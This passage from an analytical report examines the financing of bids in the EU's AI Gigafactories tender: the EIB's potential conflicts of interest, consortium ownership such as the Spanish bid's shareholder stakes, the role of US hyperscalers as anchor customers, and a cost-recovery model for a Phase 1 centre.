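If the EIB were assessing bids, its roles would conflict. It might have advised some of the bidders on the plans it was assessing, and it might hope to lend to them later. The experts also have to judge how credible a bidder's expected funding is, so the EIB could be assessing the likelihood of its own loans. Advising bidders only before the call would separate the two tasks in time, but the bank would still have an interest in the success of projects it had helped to shape.

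The tender binds outside experts to confidentiality and forbids bidders to discuss their applications with anyone they believe may be an evaluator. But a consortium seeking an EIB loan has to discuss its project with the bank in detail. The EIB could both evaluate bids and advise or lend to bidders only if it kept its evaluators strictly apart from its advisers and loan officers, with no access to each other's files. It would be simpler to appoint a different institution as evaluator, one with no plans to lend to any of the bidders.

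## Telecoms companies, cloud providers, chipmakers and banks as investors

However much the EIB lends, a consortium needs shareholders who invest cash and commercial customers who buy most of the computing time. The groups preparing bids include telecoms companies, cloud providers, a bank and a construction company. A company can join one of these groups without investing, so a list of well-known members is weak evidence that a project has funding.

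### What the participants contribute

| Contribution | What the participant gets back | When it loses money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | A share of the profits | First, if costs rise or income falls short | Telefónica, a telecoms company, in the Spanish bid |
| Loan | Interest and repayment | After the shareholders have lost their investment | A bank that finances construction |
| Equipment, services or land | Payment as a supplier or seller | If the centre cannot pay its bills | Nokia, supplying the network in a Nordic-Baltic bid |
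| Purchase of computing time | Computing capacity | If it has to pay for hours it does not need | A cloud company as anchor customer |

Some companies have more than one role, and their interests can conflict. ACS, a construction company, is a shareholder in the Spanish bid and might also want to build the centre. Suppose it won the building contract and the price later rose by €100 million. It would bear about €16 million of the increase through its 15.67% stake, but would receive the full €100 million as the builder.

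EuroHPC JU's scoring encourages consortium members to invest in the project as well as join the bid. Up to 25 of the 100 points for financial feasibility depend on the consortium's investment commitments, including money it has already secured. EuroHPC JU rejects any bid that earns fewer than 15 of these points.

EuroHPC JU prefers bidders to set up a joint company before they bid. Shareholders in such a company normally risk only what they have invested, whereas each member of a looser group is liable for the whole contract. But bidders need an average yearly turnover above €200 million over three years, which a new company cannot show on its own. If it relies on a shareholder's turnover, EuroHPC JU may require that shareholder to sign the contract or guarantee its performance, which could put more than the shareholder's investment at risk. Shareholders could also find it difficult to sell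 their stakes later, because a public governance body must approve any substantial change in a centre's ownership.

The chipmakers appear to be suppliers. Following the EU–US trade deal, the Commission signed letters of intent with the US companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to CDE Almería, the letters are meant to ensure that consortia have "seamless access to necessary hardware". That description includes no commitment by the chipmakers to invest. Access is valuable to a consortium that has only 18 months to equip its centre, but the consortium still has to pay for the chips.

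### Who owns the Spanish bid

Spain's bid has the best-documented ownership. In June 2026 the Spanish government authorised a €719 million investment through SETT, a state company that invests in technology. The investment would make SETT a shareholder in the company that submits the bid, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba una inversión de 719 millones de euros* (2026). The bid combines a main site at Móra la Nova, in Catalonia, with a second at San Fernando de Henares, near Madrid.

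The shares come from TIC's en la Web's *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026), an opinion blog that cites the newspaper El País. They are consistent with Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). The amounts in the last column are estimates that assume SETT spends the full €719 million on its stake and everyone pays the same price per share.

| Shareholder | Share | Implied investment |
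|---|---|---|
| Spanish state, through SETT | 47.99% | €719 million |
| Telefónica | 15.67% | €235 million |
| ACS | 15.67% | €235 million |
| Banco Santander | 15.67% | €235 million |
| Multiverse Computing, an AI company | 4% | €60 million |
| Government of Catalonia | 1% | €15 million |
| Total | 100% | about €1.5 billion |

The estimate is plausible because 47.99% of exactly €1.5 billion is €719.85 million, almost the sum the government authorised. If it is right, the four companies would together invest about €764 million. But the government's decision covers only the state's part, and it is unclear how much the companies have formally committed. The stakes may also change, since Diari Catalunya's *Spain commits 300 million to European AI for gigafactory bid* calls the shareholders and Catalonia's 1% "initial".

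TIC's en la Web, citing the broadcaster RTVE, puts the cost of the whole project at about €4 billion. Equity of €1.5 billion would cover 37.5% of that, leaving €2.5 billion to come from loans, further investors or the centre's own income. Santander's stake makes it a part-owner, and it would decide separately on any loan.

The blog objects that the state would supply nearly half the capital but remain in the minority, because the four companies together hold 51.01%. But the companies would all have to vote together to use that majority. SETT and Catalonia hold 48.99%, so they would need only one company's support to win an ordinary majority vote, even if it were Multiverse with its 4%. The shareholders' agreement could change this balance by giving some owners vetoes or extra board seats.

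Spain's investment through SETT, like an EIB loan, might count as "private and repayable" financing, because the tender also allows capital from public financial institutions other than the EIB in that category. If it does, almost half of the project's "private" equity would be public money, on top of what public bodies pay for computing time.

Those purchases have a separate budget. A week after authorising the €719 million, the government approved a voluntary payment of €300 million to EuroHPC for AI Gigafactories and quantum technology. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *España refuerza la autonomía tecnológica de Europa* (2026) calls the payment indispensable for Spain to compete. The Spanish state would therefore be the centre's largest owner and one of its customers.

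The bid came together late. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. The sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land at Móra la Nova was approved only in mid-November, about two weeks before bids were due (Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026)). Because the land is being sold, it is one of the project's costs and not a public contribution.

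### The other groups

| Bid | Known participants | Known sums |
|---|---|---|
| AI Gigafactory Northern (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Sweden) | Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda, Skeleton | No capital figure |
| AION (France) | Iliad's data-centre joint venture Opcore, with support from two public research bodies | No capital figure |
| Sines (Portugal) | Banco Português de Fomento, a public development bank | Up to €200 million to buy computing time |
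| Germany | Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group have expressed interest | No capital figure |

AI Gigafactory Northern is a group of five companies that plans to run several sites as one centre. It has named Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and has yet to choose a site in Sweden. Nokia would supply the network between the sites, while Nscale and Verda would bring platforms for training and running AI models (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). These are contributions in kind, and it is unclear how much cash each partner would invest.

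A project with sites in several countries also needs funding from more governments. Each host country must submit its own commitment letter, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, so the Northern group needs four letters. At least one of its sites must also reach 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own.

**AION** would use Opcore to host its centre. GENCI, France's supercomputing agency, and Inria, a computer science institute, would support its operation. The AI company Mistral has reportedly discussed joining a €10 billion French project, but that figure is the size of the whole project, not the amount any member has agreed to invest.

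Portugal has planned a gigafactory both as a national project and as part of a joint project with Spain. In March 2026 the two governments agreed to explore a joint bid (La Moncloa's *Spain and Portugal explore a joint bid* (2026)). lisboeta.news' *Portugal, Spain launch joint bid for AI gigafactory* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, put the investment at an estimated €8 billion. That is about twice the estimate for Spain's project alone, which is plausible for two sites of similar size, but the source is weak.

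On 25 June Portugal's cabinet approved €200 million and still expected to take part in an Iberian bid, according to the Portuguese Government's *AI Gigafactories boost technological sovereignty with a 200-million investment* (2026). By late October, however, Economía Digital reported that Portugal and Spain had no agreement. Its figure of €200 million for Phase 1 may therefore be for each country rather than for both together. If so, each could match the EU's Phase 1 contribution to a large centre and bid alone. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) describes Portugal's €200 million as money for computing time, so it would not help pay for construction.

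In Germany, Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, both showed interest in leading a bid. Schwarz has reportedly become less interested because the procedure is long and complicated, but no withdrawal has been confirmed.

It is unclear who bid for the large centres by 3 December, or whether any groups merged or withdrew at the last moment. EuroHPC JU's tender notice names no bidders, and bids may still be arriving if the reported extension to 30 December is correct. A press estimate of about ten bidders circulated in June, but its origin is uncertain and it predates the tender. Only three of the seven places are for large centres, and Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain were all backing plans for the largest centres when the tender opened, which is a better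 sign of competition.

### US cloud companies as anchor customers

The easiest way to secure loans for a Gigafactory may be to sign a long contract with a very large cloud company, or hyperscaler. Lenders would have more trust in its promise to pay than in a young European AI company's. But the largest hyperscalers are American, and the EU justifies the Gigafactories partly as a way to depend less on foreign technology.

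The tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers and to keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they buy and the services they sell on it. Those services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the centre, including the rule that data must stay in the EU.

Open Future objects that this could strengthen the companies Europe wants to depend on less. A US cloud company could rent new capacity in Europe without building it, and use it to sell services to European customers. The computing hours bought with public money would go to public users, but the public contract would have helped finance the whole centre.

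An industry group, EAIF (2026), had raised a similar concern in March, before the tender opened. It warned that Europe would be "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome" if non-European hyperscalers dominated the consortia or received the publicly funded capacity.

EuroHPC JU has included several safeguards:

- **Control of the consortium.** An EU-controlled company or public body must coordinate each project and actively lead it. The test of control covers vetoes, board seats, and commercial and financial links, as well as majority ownership.
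- **Screening of users.** The centre must screen everyone who uses its capacity, including a hyperscaler's own customers. The public governance body must approve agreements with non-EU entities that raise security or strategic concerns.
- **A wider customer base.** A consortium that starts with a few large customers must set out a timed plan to serve more of the European AI sector.
- **European software.** The centre should run on European-controlled cloud and AI software within the fourth year after opening.

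These rules deal better with foreign control of a consortium than with dependence on a foreign customer. London-based Nscale could join the Northern group but probably could not coordinate it. If a US company bought most of a centre's capacity, the coordinator might legally control the centre and still be unable to refuse the customer's demands, because losing the contract could leave it unable to repay its loans. In an extreme case, EuroHPC JU might treat such a contract as a commercial link that gives control.

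The requirement to find more customers is also fairly weak. EuroHPC JU sets no maximum share for one customer and no common deadline for reducing that share. Its financial assessment considers the plan for finding more customers under "business model and market strategy", which is worth 5% of the final score and also covers pricing and market analysis. European software may arrive as late as the fourth year, so most of the five-year public contract for Phase 1 could pass before a centre uses it.

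Some centres might not get built unless they accept hyperscalers as customers. A consortium could limit dependence on them by, for example, selling one hyperscaler a third of its capacity for three years and keeping the rest for others. But the contracts that look safest to lenders are likely to be larger and longer, which leaves less capacity for European companies. Excluding US customers would not make the centres fully independent because, as Stan pointed out in July, the chips would still be American.

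### Whether commercial customers can cover the costs

If its owners and lenders need an average return of 10% a year, a large Phase 1 centre with 40,000 H100-equivalents and €1.18 billion of equipment would need €311 million a year to recover the equipment cost over five years. It would also need €47 million a year for a €400 million site paid off over 20 years, €28 million for electricity (40 megawatts at €80 per megawatt-hour) and €40 million for staff, maintenance and other costs. None of these assumptions comes from a bidder.

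The centre would need about €426 million a year. Public purchases would bring in €80 million, or 19%, and commercial customers would have to provide the other €346 million. If the public bodies pay €2 an hour and use 40 million hours, 310 million hours a year remain for sale:

| Commercial price per H100-equivalent hour | Share of the remaining hours the centre must sell |
|---|---|
| €2.00 | 56% |
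| €1.50 | 74% |
| €1.20 | 93% |
| €1.00 | 112%, which is impossible |

The owners could still earn their return at €2 with more than 40% of the commercial capacity unsold, but at €1.20 they would need an almost full centre from the first day, which is unlikely for a new business.

**Chip ageing** could push the price down quickly. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 does about 60% more work per chip than the GB300 NVL72, according to EuroHPC JU's index. If the Vera Rubin system cost 20% more, a competitor could buy the same computing capacity for about 25% less. If the market price then fell by the same percentage, from €1.50 to €1.13, a centre full of GB300s would have to sell 99% of its commercial hours.

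The public contract offers limited protection against this. The price per chip-hour is fixed in Phase 1, but the tender links the Phase 2 price to the market:

$$P_{\text{new}} = 0.8 \times P_0 \times \frac{I_1}{I_0} \times \frac{M_1}{M_0} + 0.2 \times P_0$$

*P₀* is the original price per unit of performance, *I* is an inflation index and *M* is an index of market prices for AI computing. If the inflation index rises 10% and the market index halves, an original price of €2 falls to €1.28. Because the original price is the maximum, investors would bear most of a fall in market prices without benefiting from a rise.

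Electricity prices matter less than computing prices in this example. A 20% rise in the electricity price would cost about €6 million a year, whereas a 10-cent fall in the computing price, from €1.50 to €1.40, would cost about €23 million if sales volume stayed the same. Full-sized centres will use far more power. Alexandre (2026), in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*, compared the Móra la Nova site's consumption with that of 180,000 homes. Assuming 3,500 kilowatt-hours per home, that electricity would cost about €50 million a year at the price used in the example. Environmental groups and a trade union are campaigning against the centre because of its water and energy use, and their opposition could delay it.

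Demand is the hardest part to judge because it is unclear how much computing time commercial customers have agreed to buy from any of the bidders. Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded the AI research institute of Spain's national research council, questions whether centres of this kind are viable (Castaño, 2026, *Ramon López de Mántaras, experto en Inteligencia Artificial*). His doubts deserve attention, but customer contracts or market data would be stronger evidence.

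Known reactions from investors are mostly about the procedure. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said that German investors were watching the Sines project but worried about bureaucracy, The Portugal Brief reported. Schwarz reportedly lost interest for a similar reason. A long procedure is a financial risk because a consortium has to keep its investors, land and chip prices in place for months without knowing whether it will win.
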